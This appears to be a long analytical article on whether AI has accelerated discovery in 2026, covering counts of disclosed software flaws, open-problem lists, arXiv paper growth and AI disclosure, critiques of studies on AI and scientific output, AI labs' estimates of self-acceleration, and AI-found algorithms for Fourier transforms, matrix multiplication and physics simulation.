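METR made the broadest attempt at such a count in August 2026, in *How much has discovery accelerated?*. It had AI agents collect and plot dated public records of security flaws found in software, mathematical problems solved and algorithms improved. METR audited the results but warns that mistakes probably remain. It looked for changes in the slope of the plots because the importance of each discovery is hard to judge. It marked January 2026 as a possible breakpoint simply to have a definite date from which AI might have had a visible effect.

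The clearest change was in the number of security flaws disclosed. The developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 in 2025 and 36 between January and late June 2026. For OpenSSL, an encryption library, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August.

The security firm VulnCheck counted 45% more disclosed security flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more exploited ones. Attackers often take months to exploit a flaw, so the gap may narrow. Similarly, the number of solved problems in mathematics could grow much faster than the number of important problems solved.

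### Lists of open problems

Published lists of open problems partly avoid this difficulty, because a mathematician judged each problem worth solving before AI could attempt it. METR recorded progress on five of them.

| List | Length | Solved by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems (1900) | 28 parts | 12, the last in 1998 |
| Smale's problems (1998) | 18 | 5, one of them with AI |
| Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | 7 | 1, in 2002–2003 |
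| Open Problems Project, on computational geometry | 78 | 17, of which 13 by 2010 |
| Ben Green's problems (2018) | 101 parts | 13 from 2019 to 2025, and a few more in 2026 |

The AI-assisted solution on Smale's list is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

Green's list, which covers number theory and neighbouring fields, has the best baseline because mathematicians had solved its problems at a steady rate of just under two a year. Green last revised it in December 2025. In the next eight months, Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled one problem, an OpenAI model settled half of another, and Ma, Tang and Xu solved one more. Even if the half counts as a whole, the old rate would produce three or more solutions in eight months by chance about one time in eight. METR reasonably calls this only a possible acceleration.

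Paul Erdős left many more problems, but it is hard to say when people solved them. METR dated each solution by the year of the paper that Thomas Bloom's website cites for it, though Bloom warns against using the site to measure how quickly mathematicians solve the problems. The resulting graph rises in 2026, with a great many solutions credited to AI, but it also rises in 2024, when AI could prove very little. METR has no good explanation for the earlier rise. Bloom's website may have contributed to it by drawing attention to the problems, which could also explain part of the 2026 rise.

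METR considered the Hilbert and Millennium lists too sparse to show anything, but both have changed since August. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September answered one Millennium question as the Clay Institute words it. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis solved another Millennium problem, which is also on Hilbert's and Smale's lists. AI systems thus helped to solve two Millennium problems in three months, after mathematicians had solved one in the list's first 26 years.

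That is much stronger evidence of acceleration than the few extra solutions on Green's list. But it probably exaggerates the change in mathematics as a whole, because AI companies spent heavily on these particular problems. The hundreds of less famous problems in OpenAI's October release would be more representative, but they don't come from a fixed list, so there is no earlier rate to compare them with.

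### Records for algorithms

Faster simulation depends partly on better algorithms. METR followed seven long-running records of algorithmic progress and found no clear acceleration in any of them.

| Record | What it measures | Progress up to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | about 50 Elo points a year since 2013 |
| Gurobi | speed of a commercial optimisation program | annual gains of 13%, 9%, 13% and 1% from 2022 to 2025 |
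| MIPLIB | best known solutions to a library of optimisation problems | largest improvements in late 2019 and early 2020 |
| Hutter Prize | compression of a fixed extract from Wikipedia | no new record since October 2023 |
| nanoGPT | time needed to train a small language model | regular gains since September 2025, few of them credited to AI |
| CIFAR-10 | time needed to train an image classifier | an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23% |
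| Matrix-multiplication exponent | how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices | from 2.3737 to 2.3713 in six steps after 2010 |

METR found this surprising because, in January 2026, Yuksekgonul and others had reported that a simple AI system, run at trivial cost, improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried. METR suggests several explanations. People may have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws, or algorithms may be harder for AI to improve. Companies may also be keeping their improvements secret, and some of the data are poor. For example, Gurobi publishes one release a year, so its record contains nothing from 2026.

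Secrecy and poor data cannot explain the steady trend for Stockfish. Its code is public, and a third party tests every version in 20,000 games against the same opponent on the same machine. Only one change is credited to a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster. Either few people have tried hard to improve Stockfish with AI, or few easy improvements remain after more than a decade of work.

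OpenAI's October release included a lower exponent for matrix multiplication, so one of the seven records is no longer flat. The other six measure performance in practice, and the autumn's other mathematical results do not directly affect them.

### The surge in mathematics and physics papers

Most mathematicians and physicists post their papers on the website arXiv before a journal publishes them, so its monthly totals give an early measure of how much they write. New combinatorics papers averaged 368 a month in 2025, then rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July.

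In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, the physicist Contaldi (2026) fitted steady growth plus a seasonal pattern to the monthly totals since 2010, then searched for the months in which a change in the growth rate most improved the fit. Growth sped up in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT, because of a boom in AI research. It sped up again between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after companies released models that could work alone for long periods. This second date agrees with METR's choice of January. The table compares growth before and after the second change, excluding papers also listed under computer science.

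| Field | Growth in January–September 2025 | Growth in January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6% | 44% |
| Statistics | 15% | 38% |
| Quantum physics | 13% | 34% |
| High-energy theory | 4% | 22% |
| Condensed matter | 9% | 17% |
| Astrophysics | 12% | 14% |
| High-energy experiment | 14% | 11% |
| Quantitative biology | 20% | −3% |

The growth rate of paper counts increased most where researchers can do all their work at a desk. High-energy physics is the most useful comparison because its theorists and experimenters share conferences and funding. The growth rate rose fivefold for theory papers and fell for experimental papers, so a change in funding is unlikely to be the cause. The contrast disappears if one compares each group with its own earlier trend, although the experimenters' trend is very noisy.

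虎嗅网 reports a larger increase for high-energy theory, about 30% in the first ten months of 2026, after 20 years in which annual growth never exceeded 8%. Contaldi's figure may be lower because it leaves out papers also listed under computer science. Some leading theorists use AI. Edward Witten acknowledges help from Claude in his latest papers, and Juan Maldacena thanked OpenAI's models in two papers in 2026.

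Mathematicians posted 3,945 papers in September 2025 and 8,203 a year later, again excluding those listed under computer science. arXiv attributed the surge partly to a few people who submitted very large numbers of papers, and from 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Contaldi found that these heavy submitters account for only a minority of the increase. The number of different authors rose from 8,267 to 13,536, which accounts for two thirds of the growth. Single-author papers rose from 1,142 to 3,049. AI therefore seems to have helped many people finish papers, often without a co-author. The new limit did not visibly reduce submissions in the first three weeks of October.

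Some papers now take much less time to produce, including Contaldi's own. Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved the data, did the statistics and wrote the first draft in under four hours, a job that Contaldi estimates would otherwise have taken at least a working week.

These totals don't measure quality, as Contaldi acknowledges. Matthew Schwartz has the impression that many of the new physics papers are badly written but that their science is probably solid. Nobody has time to read them all, and Scott Aaronson compares the situation to an endless buffet, where even excellent food is no use to people who are already full.

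### How many papers involve AI

Authors' statements give a rough idea of how much of the surge comes from AI. The share of math preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. In August, 6% of papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reports that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI.

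In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) individually checked all 152 papers that appeared in classical analysis and representation theory during one week in September for statements about AI use. In 53 papers (35%), the authors reported using AI for the mathematics. Another 8 mentioned only other uses, such as language editing, 6 reported no AI use, and 85 had no statement. The 53 papers make up 79% of those with a statement. The true share of papers that used AI for the mathematics is therefore 35% if none of the papers without a statement did so, and 79% if they did so as often as the papers with one.

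If 35% of mathematics papers in September used AI in this way, about 2,900 did. Mathematicians posted about 4,300 more papers that month than a year earlier. So even if none of the 2,900 would have existed without AI, a third of the increase must come from undisclosed use of AI or something else.

Undisclosed AI use is probably common. According to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), researchers at Peking University found that only 76 of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed the use of AI writing tools, or about one in 40 of the papers they suspected of using AI. Disclosure among mathematicians may therefore have grown partly because they became more candid. The publisher Springer plans to require a statement on AI use with every new submission by the end of 2026, which will raise the disclosed share even if mathematicians use AI no more than before.

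### Whether scientists who use AI publish more

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared scientists who use AI with those who don't, using 2.1 million papers posted on three websites up to June 2024. They trained a detector to recognise abstracts written with a language model's help, and counted each author as an AI user from their first flagged abstract. After that, these authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv than similar authors with no flagged abstract, 53% more on a biology site and 60% more on a social science site. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, up to 89%, presumably because they saved the most time on writing in English.

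Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this way of dating adoption produces an increase even if AI has no effect. Suppose the detector flags each paper with probability p, purely at random. A month in which an author posts n papers then contains a flagged paper with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.2, the chance of at least one flag is 20% in a month with one paper and 49% in a month with three. The months before the first flag contain no flagged papers, so they tend to be months when the author posted little. If the author's output follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of μ papers a month, the average is μ(1 − p) just before the first flag and μ afterwards. Output therefore appears to rise after adoption by a factor of 1/(1 − p), a 25% increase when p is 0.2, even though the author's underlying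 rate has not changed.

The result was the same with real papers. When Renault and colleagues repeated the original analysis, output rose by about 43% on average after adoption. When they flagged papers at random instead, it rose by about 35%, and when they flagged abstracts containing an ordinary word such as "data", it rose by about 45%. Language models may still have helped these authors, but this design cannot show whether they did. In Contaldi's totals, submissions outside computer science grew by about 8% a year from 2022 to 2025, close to their historical rate, which suggests that any effect on the number of papers was small in those years.

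Kusumegi and colleagues also found that papers with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a journal or conference if they were written without a language model, but less likely to if they were written with one. Referees can therefore no longer rely on complex prose as a rough sign of quality. This change in the link between prose and publication does not depend on the date of adoption.

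*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* later accepted, covers a much longer period. It uses a language model to identify AI research among 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. It excludes mathematics and computer science, where researchers develop AI methods. About 0.75% of the papers used AI, mostly kinds older than language models. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

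The papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how widely samples of papers spread out. Samples of AI papers spread 4.63% less widely than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that researchers were working on the same popular problems without building on each other's work. The most likely reason is that AI works best on problems with plenty of data.

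Hao and colleagues call this a contraction of science, but they compared two groups of papers, not science before and after AI. Additional papers on popular topics narrow science only if they replace papers on other topics. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so any narrowing of science as a whole must have been small.

The threefold difference in output has a similar weakness to Kusumegi and colleagues' result. A scientist counts as an AI user after publishing one AI paper, so people who publish a lot are more likely to qualify. If AI appeared at random in 1% of papers, someone with 50 papers would have a 40% chance of counting as a user and someone with five papers a 5% chance, so users would look more productive even if AI were useless. Well-funded and ambitious scientists may also try new tools sooner, just as highly productive biologists adopted AlphaFold sooner. Hao and colleagues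 found that the difference remained among scientists with similar early careers, which reduces this selection bias, but they acknowledge that they cannot establish the cause.

Selection is also the main problem in research on AI and supercomputers. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, collected over five million papers that used AI and about 228,000 that acknowledged a supercomputer, published from 2000 to 2024. They counted a paper as novel if it introduced a term that later papers reused. After they adjusted for factors such as authors' institutions and earlier citations, a paper with neither AI nor a supercomputer had about a 5% chance of being novel. The chance was 7–8% with one of them and 16% with both. Papers that used both were also more likely to be among the most cited 1%, and in biochemistry and related fields, 5%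 of them were.

This fits the simulation loop, since physicists and chemists use supercomputers for large simulations. But some of the papers used the supercomputer only to train an AI model. A new term can also be the name of a program, which the research group then reuses in its own papers. Most importantly, a group with both AI expertise and supercomputer time is probably already strong, and adjusting for institutions and citations removes only part of that advantage. Bianchini and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation.

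### More citations without more discovery

Citations are a poor measure of the discovery rate even without selection. Every new paper cites others, so if researchers write twice as many papers with reference lists of the same length, total citations double whether or not they discover anything. The share of papers in the most cited 1% can't rise even if discovery speeds up, because it is fixed by definition, so AI can only change which papers are included.

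*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) also found that papers using a model ten times larger received about 1.2 times as many citations, after adjusting for field and year. Larger models also need more money and expertise, which would help a research group in other ways. The paper notes that there is no agreement on how many scientists use AI. Earlier estimates ranged from 0.75% of papers by 2025 to 5.3% in 2021, depending on the method.

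Some of the new references do not exist. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million medical papers that found one fabricated reference for every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one for every 277 in early 2026. They also report that AI-assisted papers have gained a larger share of citations without a similar gain in novelty, which fits the production-progress paradox. Most of that evidence is from before 2026, so it is weak evidence about the latest models.

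### AI companies' measurements of their own research

AI companies use the newest models throughout their research, so a general acceleration might appear there first. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. This figure measures the amount of work done, not how much faster OpenAI's models improved. The company sorted the agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks between January and August, but the agents still did little high-level planning.

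*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These rates depend partly on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. Even if agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest, research would go only about 1.9 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

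Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly accelerated AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, the company's internal index of AI capability had kept rising at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

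In an interview the following month, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Both statements could be true. AI may have begun to matter more after the company did its analysis. Or AI research may be getting harder, as chip research did, in which case AI could contribute a great deal without the index rising any faster. To tell whether AI sustains the steady trend or hardly affects it, the company would need to know how fast its models would have improved without AI.

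## Whether algorithms found by AI make simulation faster

METR tracked seven records of algorithmic progress, and OpenAI's October release changed only one, the matrix-multiplication exponent. It is the only one of the seven that doesn't measure performance in practice. A lower exponent guarantees fewer steps only for large enough matrices, which may be larger than any a simulation uses. The faster Fourier transforms that OpenAI's models found that autumn may also save steps only at sizes larger than simulations use.

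### Where simulations use Fourier transforms and matrices

A Fourier transform can turn calculus into arithmetic. Suppose a solver has to find the pressure p from an equation such as

∂²p/∂x² = g

where it already knows g. Taking the second derivative of a wave with wavenumber k simply multiplies the wave by −k². The program can therefore split g into waves, divide each wave by −k² and convert the result back into values on the grid. Many simulations of turbulence and of the clustering of galaxies do this at every time step, and some weather models use the transform in a similar way. With the fast Fourier transform of 1965, n values take about n log n steps (logarithms in this section are to base 2).

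Matrix multiplication matters most in chemistry and AI. A density functional program works with a matrix whose size grows with the number of electrons, and standard methods take about n³ steps for an n-by-n matrix, so doubling the size of a molecule takes 8 times the work. If programs could achieve an exponent of 9/4 instead of 3, doubling the size would take 4.8 times the work. Learned simulators are neural networks, which spend most of their time multiplying matrices. Solvers on a grid benefit less because each cell interacts only with its neighbours, so nearly all the entries in the matrix are zero and programs skip them.

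Multiplying very long whole numbers hardly matters to simulation, because most simulations store numbers to about 16 digits, and a chip can multiply two numbers of that length in a single operation. But the fastest methods for multiplying long numbers rely on computing Fourier transforms, so progress on either problem often helps with the other.

### Slightly fewer than n log n steps

Children learn to multiply two n-digit numbers by multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes n² small products. For 1234 × 5678, the products that belong in each column add up to 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying turns these into 7,006,652. A computer can find the column sums faster by taking the Fourier transform of both lists of digits, multiplying matching entries and transforming back.

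In 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven used a refined version of this idea to multiply n-digit numbers in about n log n steps, which most specialists believed was the fewest possible. In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that takes about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, with ε = 2^(−182).

vitalik.eth (2026), in *What AI math is like*, explains how the algorithm saves steps in the Fourier transform itself. It uses lists whose length is a product of different primes, such as 15 = 3 × 5. Each value goes into a 3-by-5 grid, in the cell given by the remainders when its position in the list is divided by 3 and by 5. Transforming the rows and then the columns gives the transform of the whole list. With k primes, the grid has k dimensions. An ordinary program would finish one dimension before starting the next, but the new algorithm works along all of them at once. Where basic steps in several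 dimensions coincide, they combine into a simpler operation called a Walsh transform, which consists essentially of additions and subtractions. The algorithm then adds and subtracts partly finished Walsh transforms from one another, which lets it complete a huge batch of them in slightly fewer steps than it would need to do each one separately.

The saving appears only with many dimensions, and adding dimensions makes the grid enormous. Even a grid whose side lengths are the ten smallest primes has about 6.5 billion cells.

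Harvey, one of the few people who could judge the new algorithm quickly, calls the improvement "gobsmackingly enormous" in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026). Earlier records improved by factors that grow far more slowly than any fixed power of log n. His description is true for large enough n, but the new method halves the number of steps only when (log n)^ε reaches 2. That requires log n to be 2^(2^182), and no computer could store a number that long.

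The first improvement to the Fourier transform, with ε = 10^(−13), was much larger but still tiny. For a million samples, it would save about three steps in ten trillion, and Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, judged that it had no practical value "for now". By comparison, people had reduced the count from about 5n log n operations in 1965 to 3.75n log n by 2023, when Alman and Rao published *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms from Matrix Non-rigidity*. That saves a quarter of the operations at any large size, but the count still grows as n log n.

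Cook added that ε might grow. Others soon found slightly larger savings, in some cases with AI. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (2026) credits OpenAI's Codex with helping to derive its bounds, write its Lean proofs and draft the text. By the end of November, OpenAI had raised ε to almost 1/2.

### Why the matrix exponent is 9/4

The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks within larger matrices reduces the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. The exponent cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. The table shows what each exponent would mean for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring constant factors.

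| Exponent | Origin | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ordinary method | 1 trillion |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 170 billion |
| 2.371 | best known in 2024 | 3 billion |
| 2.25 | OpenAI, October 2026 | 1 billion |
| 2 | what many researchers expected | 100 million |

OpenAI's method starts from polynomials, which take less computation to multiply than matrices. Multiplying a polynomial with *a* coefficients by one with *b* coefficients term by term takes *ab* multiplications. The resulting polynomial has only *a* + *b* − 1 coefficients, so a program can instead evaluate both polynomials at that many points, multiply the values at each point and work out the coefficients from the results. With ten coefficients each, this takes 19 multiplications instead of 100.

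Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, explain how to carry this saving over to matrices. Multiplying one number by a list of numbers is the simplest case of both problems, so it connects them. The method starts with many polynomial multiplications that share one factor. It replaces two of equal length with one slightly longer and one slightly shorter, then splits each long one into three much shorter ones. Two of the three come from the lowest and highest coefficients of the long polynomial, and the method fits the third between them. Once the pieces are simple enough to count as matrix multiplications, the method combines them into one large matrix multiplication. Amanov and colleagues also proved that no other combination of these steps can give an exponent below 9/4.

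OpenAI's October proof showed that such algorithms exist but did not include an explicit one. Within weeks, Rafael Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gave an explicit algorithm that uses only whole-number arithmetic, and Shpilka (2026) gave another in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

On 24 November OpenAI proved that no algorithm can have a lower exponent. Aaronson had never expected proving any minimum exponent above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science.

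The number 9/4 comes from a geometric argument, which Zhou (2026) summarises in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*. It gives each calculation a "price" that cannot rise when one calculation is converted into another. Picture three arms of length 1 that meet at a point. The tips are 2 apart, so the three distances between them add up to 6. In matrix multiplication, three indices each link a different pair of tips, so the price of multiplying n-by-n matrices is 6 log n. An ordinary multiplication involves all three tips at once, and r separate multiplications have a price of (8/3) log r. If r multiplications are enough to multiply the matrices, then

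(8/3) log r ≥ 6 log n, so r ≥ n^(9/4)

The hard part is proving that a consistent set of prices with these values exists. OpenAI proved this by contradiction, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. An algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 could repeatedly shrink networks that check whether all the words in a list are different, until they were smaller than another of OpenAI's proofs allows.

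The proof also gives a limit for each size n. A formal arithmetic circuit needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. For n = 10,000, that is about 500 million, compared with a trillion in the ordinary method. This bound rules out the last row of the table but still leaves a lot of theoretical room for better programs.

### The Fourier transform costs about n√(log n)

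The limit on the Fourier transform is much closer to current practice. On the same day in November, OpenAI proved that the transform can be computed in about n√(log n) operations in the linear-circuit model, but no fewer. In this model, a program starts with the samples and repeatedly combines two available values into a weighted sum, such as 3a − 2b. It can use any weights and reuse any value, and each sum counts as one operation. A computer has checked both halves of the proof in Lean.

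According to Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026), the faster algorithm starts from the Walsh transform, which for n values is a product of log n simple operators. When the algorithm processes many inputs together with suitably shifted signs, a polynomial predicts almost every entry of the result. The polynomial's degree grows only as the square root of the number of operators, which is where √(log n) comes from. The places where the prediction fails are known in advance, and the algorithm repairs those entries separately.

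The lower bound uses a system of weights similar to the one for matrices. A circuit with too few additions could be rewritten as the sum of two matrices, one whose rows are all combinations of a few rows and one with few non-zero entries. The weights show that the Fourier transform cannot be split this way.

The greatest possible saving over the fast Fourier transform is a factor of √(log n), which is log n divided by √(log n), where n is the number of samples. For a million samples, log n is roughly 20, so, as Maier points out, an ideal program would need only four to five times fewer operations, ignoring constant factors. For a billion samples, the saving would still be only about 5.5-fold.

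If a solver spends 20% of its time on Fourier transforms, and these actually became 4.5 times as fast, the whole solver would run about 1.18 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. In three dimensions, that would allow a grid about 4% finer.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because counting sums leaves out most of what takes time on a real computer. Programs often spend longer moving numbers between memory and the processor than doing arithmetic. The model also leaves out numerical error. If a calculation multiplies values by 10 billion and later cancels most of the result, a computer that keeps 16 digits may have only about six correct ones left. This problem is partly inherent in the new algorithms. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that about n log n operations are necessary if no weight is larger than 1. Any circuit that beats the fast Fourier transform by more than a constant factor must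 therefore use larger weights, which can magnify rounding errors.

A lower bound applies only to the model in which it is proved, and the main way around this one is to accept an approximate answer. *FFTW Alan 2008* (2008), a set of slides about a widely used Fourier transform program, described n log n as probably unbeatable "unless we give up exactness". Simulations are approximate anyway. If only a few waves in a signal are strong, a program can find those and ignore the rest, which may take far fewer operations. OpenAI's proof covers answers with a few wrong entries and a simple pattern of errors across the others, but not every approximation that a physicist would accept.

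### Galactic algorithms and Recht's criticism

Computer scientists call an algorithm galactic if it is faster in theory for very large inputs but too slow at any size used in practice. According to vitalik.eth, most of the recent algorithms found by AI seem to be galactic.

The most extreme example is an algorithm that OpenAI released in October for satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, asked ChatGPT how the algorithm worked and learned that it tries every possibility unless the formula has more than 10^(10^25) variables. The universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so the improvement would never affect a real calculation.

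Recht blames a habit much older than AI. In 1965 Jack Edmonds wanted to call his new algorithm for pairing up points in a network efficient, but he had no definition of efficiency, so he proposed one based on how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. Later researchers called an algorithm good if the growth is polynomial, such as n⁴, and bad if it is exponential, such as 2^n. By that standard n^1000 is good, although no computer could finish that many steps even for small n. Edmonds had warned that a rigid criterion might hold back practical algorithms. Recht argues that researchers followed the definition in thousands of papers and forgot what it was for, leaving complexity theory "unmoored from the realities of computation".

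Impractical methods sometimes become practical. Gauss's version of the fast Fourier transform had little practical use until there were computers. Linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, is a more recent case. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves such problems in polynomial time. The standard method had no such guarantee but was much faster in practice. Khachiyan's proof encouraged others to look for better polynomial methods, and in 1984 Narendra Karmarkar found one that led to today's interior-point methods, which commercial programs use routinely.

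This reply is correct about some algorithms, but many others never became useful. Programmers sometimes use Strassen's method for large matrices, but they have not adopted the algorithms with much lower exponents that theorists have found since the late 1980s. The useful successors also tended to be new algorithms rather than faster versions of the old ones. That gives some hope for matrix multiplication, where the lower bound leaves room for a practical method that nobody has found, but much less for exact Fourier transforms, where even an ideal successor could reduce the work by only a factor of four or five at a million samples.

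### Programs that AlphaEvolve has made faster

AI can also speed up software without proving anything about very large inputs. AlphaEvolve does this the way it searches for mathematical constructions, except that it starts from a working program and scores each new version on how well it runs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the system discards incorrect versions, even fast ones, and keeps some variety among the rest so that the search does not get stuck on one idea. If the score is running time on a real chip, it already includes the effects of memory access and constant factors.

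Google has used AlphaEvolve's results in its data centres, chips and software since at least 2025, according to Google DeepMind (2025). AlphaEvolve sped up one of Gemini's kernels, which are small programs that each run one basic operation on the chip. It made the kernel 23% faster by dividing the matrices into better-sized blocks, not by lowering the exponent of matrix multiplication. Google Cloud reports that this cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve also found a better way of scheduling tasks, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

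A 1% cut in training time saves a lot of money for a company that trains very large models, but it does little to accelerate AI. Google would need about 70 such cuts in a row to halve Gemini's training time.

The clearest benefit to simulation comes from chemistry. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Schrödinger, a company that makes software for drug and materials research, used AlphaEvolve to make its machine-learned force fields about four times faster to train and run. A force field predicts the force on every atom in a molecule, which a program uses to calculate how the atoms move. With the same computers, chemists can now test about four times as many molecules, or simulate the same ones for about four times as long. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which runs some of the world's largest scientific computers, is also using AlphaEvolve to write kernels for its machines, according to Google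 Cloud.

### Faster calculations of particle collisions

Language models have also proposed algorithms that make calculations of particle collisions more efficient, as Wehlen reported in *AI agents act as search tool for more efficient collider physics calculations* (2026). Physicists compare measurements from the Large Hadron Collider with simulated collisions, called events. The ATLAS experiment expects to need about 330 billion simulated events for one common type of collision alone. To work out how likely each event is, the simulation has to calculate its scattering amplitude repeatedly, and the computation required increases steeply with the number of particles produced.

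Gu and Krippendorf (2026), in *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs*, treated different formulas for the same amplitude as different programs and let AI agents search for faster ones. The agents could not change the test, in which each new program scored zero unless it agreed with a trusted calculation to about one part in a million (with looser limits for the hardest cases of one search).

Gu and Krippendorf ran three searches. In one, the agents replaced a general method, which builds each amplitude from smaller ones, with a method specialised for certain patterns of spin. The new program was 805 times faster on average. In another, the agents rearranged a formula so that fewer large terms cancel, which reduces numerical error. The third search, which is closest to what physicists need, covered 20 types of collision. It cut the number of arithmetic operations by a factor of 47.7, but the program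 ran only 5.9 times faster. This gap is a good reason to distrust operation counts as a measure of speed, including those in the Fourier transform theorem.

The size of these gains also depends on the starting point. Gu and Krippendorf started with simple programs in Python, a slow language, so that the agents could modify them easily. They compared the program from the third search with the software that physicists use, on collisions involving only gluons.

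| Compared with | 4 gluons | 6 gluons |
|---|---|---|
| an exact calculation in Sherpa | 10 times faster | 277 times faster |
| compiled code from MadGraph | 77.7 times slower | 13.7 times slower |

The program is therefore still slower than the best existing code, although the gap narrows as the number of gluons grows. Translating it from Python into a faster language might close much of the gap. Specialised physics programs also keep improving. *pyAmpliCol* (2026) presents one that reorganises the same kind of calculation and is substantially faster than its reference calculations on the cases tested.

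Gu and Krippendorf have not yet built their program into a complete simulation, and doing so would bring only a limited gain for the whole experiment. ATLAS expects to spend 17% to 20% of its computing on generating events when the upgraded collider runs, so even if AI made that step instantaneous, total computing would fall by at most a fifth. Simulating the detector and reconstructing the particles' paths would take as long as before.

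### How much of the link works

AI has made simulation faster in at least one case, Schrödinger's force fields. The collider programs are promising but have not yet sped up a simulation that physicists use. In both cases, AI improved a program for a specific task and could measure its progress by running the program.

By contrast, none of the theorems AI proved in the autumn has yet made a simulation run faster, although they answered questions that people had studied for half a century. Their proofs may contain ideas that programmers can use at smaller sizes, particularly for matrices. After two weeks of hard work with Claude's help, Harvey understood only a small fraction of the paper on integer multiplication, so people will probably take a while to find these ideas. AI systems could do the search themselves, since they can read the proofs much faster and test any resulting program on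 a real machine.

None of these cases completes the simulation loop, which would require using the faster simulation to get an idea for the next improvement. AlphaEvolve got its ideas from language models and its feedback from timing tests, so making the force fields four times faster did not make it better at finding the next speed-up. Schrödinger's chemists may discover new molecules sooner with the faster force fields, but those molecules would not make simulations faster.

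## How learned simulators compare with numerical solvers

The algorithms in the previous section do the same calculation as older ones in fewer steps, so their answers differ only by rounding. A learned simulator only imitates a solver, so its answers aren't guaranteed to be right, but it can take thousands of times less compute to run.

### What it costs to make one

Researchers make a learned simulator in four steps:

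1. They run a numerical solver many times from different starting conditions and save the results. They can add measurements if they have them.
2. They train a neural network on most of these results. The network receives the state of the system at one moment and predicts the state a short time later, and training adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the average error.
3. They test the network on results that they kept out of the training. A long simulation feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so small errors can build up. The test therefore has to include long runs.
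4. They use the network in place of the solver.

The first two steps cost a lot before the network has saved anything. The network pays for itself after

break-even number of runs = (cost of data + cost of training) / (cost of a solver run − cost of a learned run)

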